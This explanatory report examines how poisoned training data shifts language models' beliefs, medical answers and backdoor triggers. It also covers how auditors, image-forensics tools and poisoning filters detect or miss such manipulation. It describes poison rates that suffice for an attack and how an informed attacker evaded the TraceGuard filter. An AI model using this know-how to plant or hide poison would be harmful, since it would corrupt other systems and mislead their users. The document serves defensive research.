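Graf and colleagues tested belief poisoning in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with poisoned text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. Without poison, their largest model preferred the statement favouring the attacker's chosen company 52.5% of the time, close to chance. With 0.001% poison, this rose to 63.7%, and a hundred times as much poison raised it only to 71.5%.

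Their models trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so we can calculate how much poisoned text each one received. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.1% poison and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01% both trained on between 2.6 and 2.9 million poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. At a tenth of those rates, the shifts were 9.5 and 11.1 points. In both comparisons, the smaller model had ten times the proportion of poison, but the two models received about the same amount and shifted by about as much. The models also differed in size, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, but it fits what Souly and colleagues found for triggers.

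Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning on sample requests and answers, then removed most of the shift. In the largest model, 2 to 4 points remained regardless of the original rate.

Medical misinformation is a more worrying example. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset popular with model developers. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. Their institution, NYU Langone, calls the added risk of medical harm significant. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the corrupted models still performed as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have detected the poisoning.

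The 0.001% in this study is about six times the share that 250 documents made up in Souly and colleagues' largest dataset. A percentage from a single setting can't show whether the amount of misinformation or its proportion caused the harm, and the answer may depend on the topic. The study's supplement shows that depression, strokes and blood pressure come up often in The Pile, mostly in papers and abstracts from the PubMed collections. The names of particular medicines are among the rarest terms, so the dataset has far fewer reliable passages to offset a false claim about a rare medicine.

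### When clean data dilutes poison

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, explain mathematically why the amount of competing clean data should matter. They studied how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text as ε, the poisoned share of its training data, increases. In their training runs, this damage followed a power law in ε with a fractional exponent. If the training objective varied smoothly with ε, the damage would instead grow as ε², so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. To find out how a fractional exponent could arise, they built a much simpler statistical model that they could solve exactly.

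In the simple model there are P separate things to learn, and each of D training examples carries information about one of them, chosen at random. Each thing to learn therefore gets D/P examples on average, of which a share ε is poisoned. Two situations follow:

- If D/P is small, most things to learn receive no poison at all. But where a poisoned example does land, there are too few clean ones to outweigh it, and the error is large.
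- If D/P is very large, everything receives some poison, but clean examples always outnumber it. The error is small everywhere and depends on the proportion.

The model also limits how much any extreme example can count. A low limit throws away rare but genuine information, while a high limit lets poison through. Halder and colleagues calculated that, with the best possible limit and one typical distribution of the data, the damage grows as the square root of ε when clean examples are scarce and in direct proportion to ε when they are plentiful. Removing 99% of the poison would then cut the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

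A backdoor trigger looks like an extreme case of scarcity. If no clean document contains the trigger, the poisoned documents are the only evidence of what should follow it, however many clean documents are added. That would explain why a fixed number of poisoned documents was enough at every size. On a subject with plenty of clean text, the proportion of poisoned text within that subject should matter more.

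This explanation is an inference, though, because Halder and colleagues measured a general loss of quality, not backdoors, and they treat the link from their simple model to real language models as a hypothesis. The results of Graf and colleagues also don't fit it well. The web has plenty of text about Boeing and Airbus, yet extra clean data did not seem to dilute the poison. Perhaps only text that ranks one company above the other competes with the poison, and few pages do that. An experiment could test the explanation by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed and varying only the amount of clean text on the same topic.

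If the explanation is right, a single rate for a whole corpus is a poor measure of danger. An auditor would learn more from rates by topic. Chinese state media, for example, made up 1.64% of documents overall but 24% of those on one subject.

### Why random sampling struggles

If 250 documents in a corpus of 250 million were poisoned, the base rate would be one in a million. At 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus would hold 250 billion tokens, about as many as Souly and colleagues' largest dataset. That is small by current standards, since *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens.

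Suppose an auditor draws n documents at random from a dataset in which a share p is poisoned. The chance that none of them is poisoned is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if the auditor finds no poisoned documents, the 95% upper bound on the poisoned share is about 3/n. If one document in a million is poisoned, the auditor needs to draw about three million documents for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document.

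| Documents examined, none poisoned | 95% upper bound on the poisoned share | Poisoned documents that the example corpus could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 750,000 |
| 20,621 (the size of Bik's survey) | 1 in 6,900 | 36,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,500 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 250 |

Checking three million documents at one minute each would take one person 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. Finding a single poisoned document would not give a useful estimate, because one hit in three million is compatible with anything from about 2 to 460 poisoned documents in the example corpus. Narrowing the margin of error to about plus or minus half the estimate would take around 16 hits, which would require a sample of about 16 million documents.

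The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every poisoned document in the sample. An auditor who recognises only half of them must examine six million documents to have the same chance of finding one. If the auditor cannot recognise a certain kind of poison at all, no sample is large enough to find it, and a clean result is no evidence that it is absent.

### What a prevalence study would need

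Estimating how much training data is poisoned first requires a definition of poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers use the field's terms inconsistently. Some use "stealthiness" to mean that poison is hard to detect, and others to mean that the attacker poisons only a small fraction of the data. Examiners can rarely see intent in a document, so they could instead count things they can check, such as text from a documented campaign, or groups of documents that demonstrably change a model trained on them. Bik and colleagues sorted image duplications by type without ruling on misconduct, and a poisoning survey could likewise give separate totals for admitted poisoning, suspected poisoning and material that is merely false or propagandistic.

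Researchers running such a survey would also have to decide what to count and which data to examine. The same campaign can span many documents but few hosts, so they should report both counts and also group near-identical documents. They should examine a finished corpus rather than a raw crawl, because Graf and colleagues estimate that most comments planted on web pages would never reach a corpus. For a dataset of links, they would have to keep the files they examined, since the content at a link can change. The corpus also has to be open, because commercial developers do not disclose theirs.

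Simple random sampling is inefficient for finding something so rare, so a survey can sample more heavily where poison is more likely and correct for this afterwards. Graf and colleagues detected comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. If the same share of the example corpus had comment sections, and all of its poison came in through comments, sampling about 100,000 of those documents would give the same 95% chance of finding poison as sampling three million from the whole corpus. This depends on guessing correctly where the poison is, so the survey would still need a smaller sample from everywhere else.

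The most practical design probably combines an automated search of the whole corpus, as in the prompt-injection survey, with a random sample of the documents that the search passed. Two examiners should judge each document independently. The search would give a minimum count, and the sample would put an upper limit on how much recognisable poison the search missed. If the examiners found no poison in a sample of 30,000 passed documents, that limit would be one in 10,000, so the example corpus could still contain 25,000 poisoned documents.

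## How do investigators find a manipulated figure?

Investigators usually start with quick checks on one figure, then search the rest of the paper and other published papers. They mostly look for copying. A copy is good evidence because anyone can compare the two images without access to the laboratory's records.

### Looking, brightening and subtracting

Investigators enlarge the figure and look for the same detail in two places. Scratches, specks of dust and other blemishes are better clues than the bands or cells being studied, because similar experiments should produce similar bands but not the same blemishes.

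Next, the investigator changes the contrast. The background of a blot can look evenly pale even though its pixels differ slightly in brightness. Stretching that narrow range of brightness to run from black to white makes the differences visible. They may reveal a rectangle with an unusually smooth texture, or a straight vertical edge where someone joined two lanes. But JPEG compression leaves small square blocks around dark bands, and a beginner can mistake these for the edges of a pasted patch.

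If two panels look alike, the investigator lays one over the other and rotates, flips or resizes it until the details line up. As a stricter test, software then calculates |A − B|, the difference in brightness between the panels at each pixel. In the resulting image, any region the panels share is almost black, though seldom completely, because resizing and compression change each file a little. Other regions are visibly brighter.

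The Office of Research Integrity shares tools for this work, but Acuna, Brookes and Kording (2018) still call it tedious in *Bioscience-scale automated detection of figure element reuse*. A paper with 40 panels has 780 pairs to compare, before counting any rotations or flips.

### Matching by keypoints

Software can make these comparisons much faster by reducing each image to a list of distinctive points. Acuna, the data scientist who led the project, and his colleagues did this in four steps:

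1. **Find distinctive points.** An algorithm called SIFT picks out keypoints, which are small spots with a strong local pattern, such as the corner of a band. It describes the surroundings of each spot with a list of numbers that stays nearly the same if someone rotates, resizes or brightens the image. The figures had about 1,000 keypoints each on average.
2. **Match nearest neighbours.** For each keypoint, the software finds the two others with the most similar descriptions. It accepts the closest one only if its distance is 60% or less of the distance to the second closest. A spot that resembles many others about equally therefore gets no match. The software also drops matches less than 40 pixels apart.
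3. **Cluster the points.** Keypoints that lie within about 30 pixels of one another form a cluster, and the software discards clusters that cover less than 40 by 40 pixels. If more than three keypoints in one cluster match the same other cluster, it pairs the two.
4. **Fit one geometric transformation.** If one region is a copy of the other, a single combination of shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting should carry all the points across. The software searches for that combination with a method called RANSAC, which fits many small random sets of matches and keeps the fit that agrees with the most other matches. It rejects the pair if fewer than 80% of the keypoints fit, if the average squared error exceeds 40, or if the slant exceeds 15 degrees.

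The last step matters most for avoiding false matches. Unrelated images may share a few similar spots, but those spots are unlikely to have the same arrangement. The transformation has six adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost any three pairs of points exactly. Only further pairs that fit the same transformation are evidence of copying, so the software requires more than three.

### A scan of 760,036 articles

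Acuna and colleagues applied this method to 760,036 articles they obtained in early 2015 from the PubMed Open Access Subset, a free collection of mostly biomedical papers. The articles contained 2,628,959 images, of which about 2 million remained after the team removed equations. Comparing every figure with every other would have taken too much computing, so they compared figures only across papers with the same first or last author.

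Most of the matches were trivial, because figures are full of repeated axis labels and arrows. To remove these, the team trained a classifier to recognise matches that showed biological material, using features such as colour, brightness and texture. To save reviewers' time, they set a strict threshold that would let through only 0.5% of non-biological matches, even though it would also let through only 13.1% of the biological ones.

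This left 30,870 matches in 17,069 figures from 11,814 articles. Acuna and colleagues report that about 6% of all matches were biological. At that base rate, a classifier with these error rates has a precision of about 63%, so over a third of the remaining matches were probably still labels or other non-biological content.

The three researchers reviewed 3,714 matches themselves, with access to the captions and full papers. All three looked at 1,055 of the matches, and one or two looked at each of the rest. On average, they judged 9% of matches to be at least suspicious, 5.7% at least potentially fraudulent and 3.6% fraudulent. Their standards differed, since one reviewer considered 3.6% of matches at least suspicious and another 10.7%.

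The reviewers agreed 94% of the time on whether a match was fraudulent, but chance alone could produce nearly as much agreement. Two reviewers who each flagged 3.6% of matches as fraudulent at random would agree about 93% of the time, because both would pass nearly every match. The intraclass correlation, a statistic that takes better account of this, was 0.48 for the reviewers' scores. That is only "fair" by a common rule of thumb.

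Acuna and colleagues estimated from these verdicts that 0.59% of all the articles contained fraudulent reuse. Most of that figure is extrapolation. If 3.6% of the 11,814 flagged articles were fraudulent, that would be about 425 articles, or 0.06% of the collection. The rest comes mainly from a correction for the biological matches that the classifier discarded, which assumes these were fraudulent as often as the ones it kept.

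The paper also describes the 0.59% as the share that all three reviewers would call fraudulent, which is doubtful. Pooling the three reviewers' separate votes gives exactly the 9% for suspicious matches, so the 3.6% behind the estimate is probably an average too. A unanimous rate would be lower. But the scan could not find copying between unrelated authors, and including it would raise the total.

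Of the matches that the reviewers called fraudulent, 43% linked two different articles, 28% linked two figures in one article and 29% were within a single figure. The team did not publish its list of articles, because a mistaken accusation could damage someone's career.

### Searching across unrelated papers

Paper mills sell to customers who have no connection with one another, so comparing papers by the same authors is a poor way to detect the mills. A database search like Imagetwin's avoids this problem. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* (Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha, 2024) describes an open method that runs a similar search and then maps the copying it finds.

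Investigators first cut each figure into panels and keep the types they most often find manipulated, such as blots and micrographs. A neural network trained to classify ordinary photographs then turns each panel into a list of numbers, called a learned representation. The list stays similar when someone crops, recolours or compresses the picture. Software can compare two lists far more quickly than it can match two sets of keypoints.

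For each panel, the method uses a quick comparison to retrieve the 400 most similar panels from other papers, then applies a keypoint check to at most 300 of them. In the largest test collection, checking every panel against all others of its type would have taken about 209 million comparisons. The limit of 300 reduces this to at most about 11 million. But the method can miss a copy if the quick comparison ranks it too low.

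The keypoint check requires at least 20 matching points that fit one transformation. The software repeats the check with a mirror image, because SIFT does not recognise flipped patterns. It then draws a boundary around the matched points in each panel and calculates what share of the panel they cover. This share can differ between the two panels. If panel P is a crop showing half of panel R, the match covers all of P but only half of R. The method links two panels if the match covers at least 1% of either one.

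These links form a graph, with panels as dots and shared content as lines between them. Panels connected directly or through other panels belong to the same group. To make a group readable, the software removes redundant lines and keeps those that represent the most shared content. A panel with many links may be close to the source of the copying, so it is a good place to start investigating. A second graph connects whole papers in the same way.

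Cardenuto and colleagues tested the method on 121 papers that Bik and others suspected of coming from one mill, mixed with about 4,600 papers with no known problems. It linked papers from the mill even though their authors and subjects appeared unrelated. However, if A matches B and B matches C, the graph puts all three in the same group, so a single false match can merge two unrelated groups. The team left charts and plots out of its experiments because charts of quite different data often look alike and could produce false matches.

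Such a graph shows inferred provenance, a line of copying that investigators work out afterwards from the content alone. It shows that two panels share content, but not which came first or whether both came from an unpublished third image. In *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer the direction of copying from compression. An edited and resaved JPEG carries traces of two rounds of compression, while its source carries only one. Their system also stores the links it finds, so it can follow them to heavily altered versions that no longer resemble the image under investigation. Searching 10 million images took 3 seconds on average, compared with 12 minutes for an earlier method.

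Lai and colleagues worked with ordinary pictures like those that circulate on social media. Publishers often convert and recompress figures, which may destroy the traces their method needs to tell a source from a copy.

Grouping documents by shared content could suit a training corpus, where most documents have no reliable author. The same unusual passage in 50 documents on unrelated sites would stand out, even if a single planted document might look unremarkable. This is an inference from the image work. Curators would face more innocent copying than image investigators do, because web pages often repeat quotations, licences and press releases.

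### Could the match be a coincidence?

Accused authors sometimes say that two images look alike by chance. *Estimating a Null Model of Scientific Image Reuse to Support Research Integrity Investigations* (Acuna and Xiang, 2020) tries to estimate how likely such a coincidence is by measuring how common different visual features are.

They took up to 500 keypoints from each of 7,636,156 published figures and described each one with 256 yes-or-no comparisons of brightness. They condensed these into 16 counts and sorted a sample of about 135 million keypoints into 20,000 clusters. The estimated probability of a feature x is then

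p(x) = Σⱼ p(Cⱼ) × p(x₁ | Cⱼ) × … × p(x₁₆ | Cⱼ),

where p(Cⱼ) is the share of keypoints in cluster j, and the other terms give the frequency of each of the feature's 16 counts within that cluster. Features from micrographs turned out to be the rarest and those from text the most common, with western blots in between. A match between two micrographs is therefore stronger evidence than an equally close match between two blots.

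Acuna and Xiang caution that the rarity of a feature is not the probability of reuse. The size of the search matters too. Their collection contains about 29 trillion possible pairs of figures. If a resemblance had a one-in-a-billion chance of arising between any two unrelated figures, a search of all the pairs would still turn up about 29,000 examples. The same resemblance would be much stronger evidence if an investigator had suspected that pair beforehand.

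For some plots, the calculation is more direct. Many charts are vector graphics, which store the coordinates of each point as numbers rather than pixels. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, recover these numbers and calculate how likely two sets of points are to agree by accident. If each coordinate can take 2ᵇ distinguishable values and n points all match, the probability is at most

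2^(−2nb).

With 20 points and b = 10, this is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹²⁰. A match at a single point has a probability of about one in a million, so it is weak evidence when someone scans a large literature.

The formula assumes that the values are evenly spread and independent, but real data often are not. If two laboratories both took measurements every hour, the horizontal positions would match automatically, which would halve the exponent. Each point on a smooth curve can also be largely predicted from its neighbours, so 20 points may carry only as much information as a few independent ones. The result can still be tiny, but the investigator has to justify it for the particular plot, and even a convincing result does not rule out an honest mistake.

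### How well do current tools perform?

For several years, the main test of biomedical image forensics was BioFors, a 2021 dataset that separated copying between images from copying within a single image. *Rescind* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026) uses the same division. Its main test uses 17,269 images from papers that Bik and colleagues had examined, so the duplications are real rather than artificial.

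They score each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guesswork. Unlike simple accuracy, it gives no credit to a detector that calls everything genuine because most images are. The scores below are for deciding whether an image contains a duplication:

| Detector | Copying between images | Copying within an image |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT keypoints | 0.14 | Not reported |
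| DF-ZM, which compares small patches across the whole image | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| TruFor, a neural network for ordinary photographs | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MONet, a neural network for biomedical images | 0.44 | Not reported |
| Integscan, Nandi and Natarajan's own system | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The low score for keypoints fits what *BioTamperNet* (2026) says about traditional detectors, which is that they work well on ordinary photographs but perform poorly on the subtle textures of biomedical images. But neural networks are not always better. The older patch-matching method was much better at detecting copying within an image than TruFor, which was designed for a different kind of picture.

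Even a specialised system performs worse on types of image missing from its training data. When Nandi and Natarajan left one type out of Integscan's training data and tested it on that type, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was between 63% and 72%, compared with 79% with the full training data. The score was lowest for flow cytometry plots, although they look simple.

Investigators can also use general-purpose AI models that accept both images and text, and so can read captions as well as figures. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of these models on 4,054 questions about manipulated figures, including 152 based on real retracted papers. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best overall score, 56%, on an index that penalises uneven performance.

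GPT-5 correctly identified 73% of artificial examples made by copying an object within a panel, but only 44% of those made by combining parts of two panels. A copied object leaves two similar regions to compare, while a combined panel may show only a faint edge. The model was also poor at locating the manipulation. On average, the area shared by the region it marked and the true region was 24% of the total area the two covered.

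In another task, the models saw two panels and had to name every operation that turned one into the other, such as rotation or resizing. GPT-5's F1 score fell from 38% when there was one operation to 17% when there were three. A model that noticed the copying but named the wrong operation also lost marks, so these scores don't show that GPT-5 overlooked most of the copies.

Ma and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. *SciFigPlag-Bench* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,582 pairs of figures in which one reused the other and 2,541 pairs that merely looked alike. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 99.8% of the reused pairs, and GPT-5.4 recognised 99.0%. Their precision was 93.3% and 76.8%, which means Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged about 7% of the lookalikes and GPT-5.4 about 30%.

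Explaining the match was harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified both what had been reused and how it had changed in 52% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. When the reuse involved part of a figure, Claude correctly located that part in both images 64% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 74% of the time.

Cui and colleagues made the task easier by giving the models figures that were already paired. An investigator usually has one suspicious figure and millions of possible sources. These models could help check a short list from a database search, but they would need a lower false-positive rate to check candidates in bulk. If one candidate pair in 1,000 were real reuse, a detector with a 7% false-positive rate would raise about 70 false alarms for every true one. Performance on real cases may also differ, because about three quarters of the reused pairs were synthetic.

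### Images that have no copy

These methods detect copying and edited edges, but an entirely invented image may contain neither. Investigators then have to decide whether the image came from an experiment at all, which current detectors can't do reliably.

A detector may do well on images from the AI generators that its developers used for training and fail on images from a new one. To test this, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAN-Blot*, built their own generator of synthetic western blots and ran six published detectors on its output. The table gives the share of images that each detector flagged as AI-generated:

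| Detector | 1,640 synthetic blots | 151 cropped laboratory blots | 195 uncropped laboratory photographs | 1,654 published blots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 30.8% | 0% | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| UnivFD | 25.3% | 6.6% | 28.2% | 22.1% |
| Effort | 18.1% | 34.4% | 31.8% | 28.5% |
| FatFormer | 1.0% | 0% | 2.1% | 0% |
| LNCLIP-DF | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| NPR | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Effort detector flagged genuine blots more often than synthetic ones. FatFormer, LNCLIP-DF and NPR raised few false alarms, but only because they flagged almost nothing. RINE did best, but its recall fell from 31% to 11% on another 360 synthetic blots that the researchers had checked for visual plausibility. This second set is a more realistic test, because a fraudster would presumably also discard images that looked wrong.

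Developers built these six detectors mainly for ordinary photographs and faces, but detectors designed for blots were also unreliable. One separated real from synthetic blots in its own test set but gave the new synthetic blots much the same scores as real ones. Another can run in 120 configurations. Their median accuracy, averaged over real and synthetic images, was 49.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four exceeded 60%, but an investigator facing an unknown generator could not know in advance which four to use.

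Shao and colleagues also submitted a set of example images to Imagetwin and a similar commercial service, Proofig, and neither flagged any as AI-generated. The check was too small to establish how often the services miss synthetic images, and it isn't evidence against their ability to find duplicates, which is a separate task.

Experts had trouble too. Two molecular biologists and a computer-vision researcher with experience of misconduct investigations failed to identify 81% of the synthetic blots as synthetic, but they judged only 56% to have both plausible bands and a plausible background. They evidently noticed faults in many images that they did not call synthetic, perhaps because real blots are often untidy. It is hard to judge how well they could distinguish synthetic blots from real ones unless we know how often they would call a real blot synthetic.

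General-purpose models show a similar weakness. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5 recognised 44% of panels that were wholly or partly AI-generated, and the best model recognised 67%. The newer models that Cui and colleagues tested may do better, but their benchmark covers reused images, not AI-generated ones.

Shao and colleagues argue that investigators should look for patterns that no real experiment could produce, instead of general signs of AI. Faint bands, smooth backgrounds and blurred edges may look artificial to someone used to photographs, but they occur in genuine blots. Nobody can train a detector of impossible patterns until experts have labelled many examples, which they describe as an open problem. For now, the surest way to check a suspicious figure that matches no other image is to ask for the original data.

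Curators of training data have the same problem when a poisoner writes each document separately, because the documents share no passage to match. Detecting AI-generated text would be a weak substitute even if it worked perfectly. An AI-generated blot is fraudulent if the authors present it as an experimental result, but an AI-generated web page may be harmless, and a poisoned page may be written entirely by a person.

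## How well do current defences find poisoned examples?

The best current filter removed 98% of the poison in its developers' tests, but in another recent study five of ten filter set-ups found none. A filter's performance depends heavily on the type of poison. Researchers have tested these filters on collections of up to about 590,000 examples, where poison was thousands of times more common than in the example corpus, which has one poisoned document in a million. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the filters would work on pretraining data.

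Developers can remove suspicious examples before training, limit each example's effect during training, or check the finished model. According to Li and colleagues' survey of multimodal models, checks on a finished model usually need access to its internal values and a small set of clean data.

### Outliers inside a trained model

Two methods from 2018 look for poison in a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce for each example. Both need a model that has already trained on the suspect data, because they look for the effects of that training.

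Activation clustering takes all the training examples with one label and sorts them into two groups by their representations in a layer near the output. Suppose someone has put a trigger on pictures of cats and labelled them as dogs. The model then relies on different features for those pictures than for real dogs, so they should form the smaller group. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reports near-perfect scores for this method on handwritten digits and tiny photographs. It cautions that the method fails when the groups overlap, for instance when the poisoned pictures carry correct labels.

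The spectral signatures method ranks the examples instead. Let hᵢ be the representation of example i, μ the average for all examples with the same label, and v the direction in which those representations vary most. The score is

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²,

and the defender removes the examples with the highest scores.

This works only if the poison causes much of the variation. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation lies a distance d from the average clean one. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If clean examples have a variance of about 1 in every direction and d is 10, poisoning 5% of the examples adds 4.75, so v lies almost along that line. If only one example in a million is poisoned, the poison adds just 0.0001, and v will follow some ordinary difference between the examples.

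Labels help when the poisoned examples are concentrated under one of them. If 250 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned and all 250 have the same label, they make up 0.5% of the collection but 5% of the 5,000 pictures with that label. Pretraining text has no such labels. Curators could group documents by topic, but this would help only if the poisoned documents were concentrated in a few topics.

SPECTRE, a 2021 refinement, first estimates the ordinary variation using a method that a few outliers cannot distort, which makes poisoned examples stand out more. Gupta and Passerone describe it as highly effective when less than 1% of the data is poisoned, but computationally demanding for very large datasets.

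A backdoor can leave a clear mark in a language model's representations, but the mark is much easier to find for someone who already knows the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes an experiment on 40 language models with planted backdoors. For each backdoor, the researchers separately averaged the representations of prompts that set it off and those of other prompts, then scored new prompts by their position along the line between the two averages.

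The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random bad item a higher score than a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. At the best layer, the median AUC was 0.993. In a separate experiment, software learned 16,384 simpler features from each layer of a poisoned model without any information about the trigger, but the researchers could not link any of those features to the backdoor.

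### Reading the examples one by one

Anomaly detectors learn what normal examples look like and flag those that differ most from that pattern, so they do not need a model trained on the suspect data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested three of them on 5,140 fine-tuning examples, each a mathematical instruction with a response. About 2% of the examples (100) were poisoned in an attempt to make the finished model reveal questions that other people had contributed.

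The first detector, CVDD, compares each text with several learned summaries of normal text. The second, DATE, trains a model on small prediction tasks about words and whole passages. The third, SIK, looks for texts whose representations are isolated from the rest. Furukawa and Oprea ran each detector on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together, and set it to flag 2% of the examples. This setting was generous because a real defender would not know what share of the examples was poisoned. They also asked a language model to judge each instruction and response pair on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy.

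Five of these ten set-ups found no poison. CVDD, run on the responses alone, did best, with a recall of 39% and a precision of 37%. The language-model judge had a recall of 4% and a precision of 1.7%, which implies that it flagged around 235 examples, or 4.6% of the data, and so did no better than random selection.

When DATE read only the instructions, it seemed to match CVDD, with a recall of 40%, but its precision was just 2%. Furukawa and Oprea had removed repeated text before running the detectors. Both figures would make sense if only about five distinct poisoned instructions were left and DATE found two of them. The poisoned examples had apparently reused a few instructions many times. An investigator of scientific images would treat such repetition as a clue, but here it was removed before the detectors ran.

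The judge's failure is less surprising because the poisoned examples were ordinary mathematics, with no harmful or garbled content, and it assessed each pair separately. A more capable judge might do better, but only if the individual examples contained something it could detect.

### Comparing examples with one another

Poisoned examples can look harmless individually, but together they have to teach the model the same thing. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, built a filter for collections of captioned images around this idea. It works in four steps:

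1. **Find neighbours.** Publicly available encoders produce a representation of every image and caption. The software finds the ten most similar images for each image and the ten most similar captions for each caption.
2. **Measure mismatches.** If similar pictures have very different captions, something may be wrong. One measure is (1/10) Σ tᵢ · tⱼ, where tᵢ represents the caption of image i and the sum covers the captions tⱼ of its ten nearest images. A low value is suspicious. Five other measures include the same comparison in reverse, how often a phrase recurs in the collection, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better.
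3. **Combine the rankings.** The software builds five rankings from the six measures and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%.
4. **Decide how much to remove.** It looks for a group with much higher counts than the rest of the collection. If the members share an unusual phrase, it can replace the group with all the examples that contain that phrase, including some that ranked lower.

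Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 combinations of attack and dataset without changing its settings. The table gives the average share of poisoned and clean examples that each filter removed:

| Filter | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC, in which AI models judge whether image and text agree | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIPScore, a standard measure of how well a caption fits | 36.5% | 4.6% |
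| Detect-CLIP, which looks for unusual neighbourhoods | 7.4% | 3.8% |

The team then trained models on the filtered data. In 13 of the 19 tests, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. Against an attack called BadCLIP++, TraceGuard cut the success rate from 89% to 4%. Removing the same number of examples at random left it at 89%, so the drop was not simply due to having less data.

Removing most of the poison did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in one attack, yet the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had found left a success rate of 79%, compared with 1.6% after removing all the poison. This fits the earlier evidence that a small amount of poison can be enough for an attack to succeed. Anyone assessing a filter should therefore test a model trained on the remaining data, as well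 as count the poison the filter caught.

TraceGuard also cannot detect whether a collection contains poison. It always selects a group to remove, even when no group stands out. It removed 5% to 10% of each of three clean collections and 20% of a clean mixture from several sources. In that mixture, it discarded 41% of the examples from one source and 6% of those from another. A curator who ran it on a clean dataset would lose useful data and might wrongly conclude that someone had poisoned the dataset.

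TraceGuard's performance also depends heavily on the encoders. Li and colleagues repeated the 19 tests with four other pairs of encoders, and average recall was 72%, 67%, 63% and 28%. The 98% may therefore partly reflect settings that happen to suit the original pair. When the team assumed that an attacker knew how TraceGuard worked, recall against one attack fell from 100% to 13%, and the attack stayed just as strong. For two other attacks, the changes that hid the poison from TraceGuard also made the attacks much weaker.

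The share of poison ranged from about 0.3% of the examples for BadCLIP++ to half in another test. Success at one low rate did not guarantee success at another. TraceGuard found all of the BadCLIP++ poison in the main test, but when the team built new collections with different amounts of it, TraceGuard found none at any of the four levels below 5%, despite removing a tenth of the data each time.

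The main steps took three to four hours on the largest collection, which had 591,753 examples. If the time grew in proportion to the data, the example corpus would take about two months on the same equipment, though a large developer could shorten this by using more machines. A bigger obstacle for text corpora is that most of TraceGuard's measures compare images with captions, and a plain text document has no second version to compare it with.

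### Training a detector on known poison

Unlike the filters described so far, Gupta and Passerone's detector needs labelled examples of the poison it is meant to detect. They passed normal and altered images through ImageBind, a pretrained model, and gave the resulting representations to four standard classifiers. The best of these, a support vector machine, made no mistakes on the other 900 images in a set of 1,000 even when it had trained on only 100. It also performed best in larger tests, with up to 70,000 normal and 70,000 altered images.

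This is good evidence that the detector recognises one kind of altered image. Gupta and Passerone altered the images with a technique for making an already trained classifier misread a picture. They did not train a classifier on the altered images, so it is unclear whether the images would have poisoned one. The large tests also used the same technique as the detector's training images. On 100 images altered with a different technique, C&W, detection was noticeably worse. Detectors of AI-generated western blots also do worse on images from an unfamiliar generator.

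Half of the images in the main tests were altered, so even a detector with many false alarms could have had high precision. Checking the example corpus would require a far lower false-positive rate.

### Tracing a bad answer to its training examples

Training-data attribution starts from something the model has done and estimates which examples contributed to it. One common approach uses gradients. The gradient for an example is a list of numbers showing how the model's error on that example would change if each parameter increased slightly. Let g(z) be the gradient for training example z and g(b) the gradient for the bad answer. One training step on z makes the bad answer more likely by an amount roughly proportional to

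g(b) · g(z).

Suppose a model has two parameters and g(b) is (2, −1). A training example with the gradient (3, 0) scores 6, so it pushed the model towards the bad answer. One with the gradient (1, 2) scores 0, so it had almost no effect. A fuller estimate adds up these scores at several stages of training.

Attribution can find a poisoned document that looks ordinary, because it scores documents by their effect on the model rather than their appearance. But someone must first have seen the bad behaviour, which for a backdoor usually means knowing the trigger. Attribution also takes a lot of computation. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a corpus of 250 million documents, the gradients would contain more than 3 × 10¹⁸ numbers, so investigators would have to compress them or score only a short list of documents.

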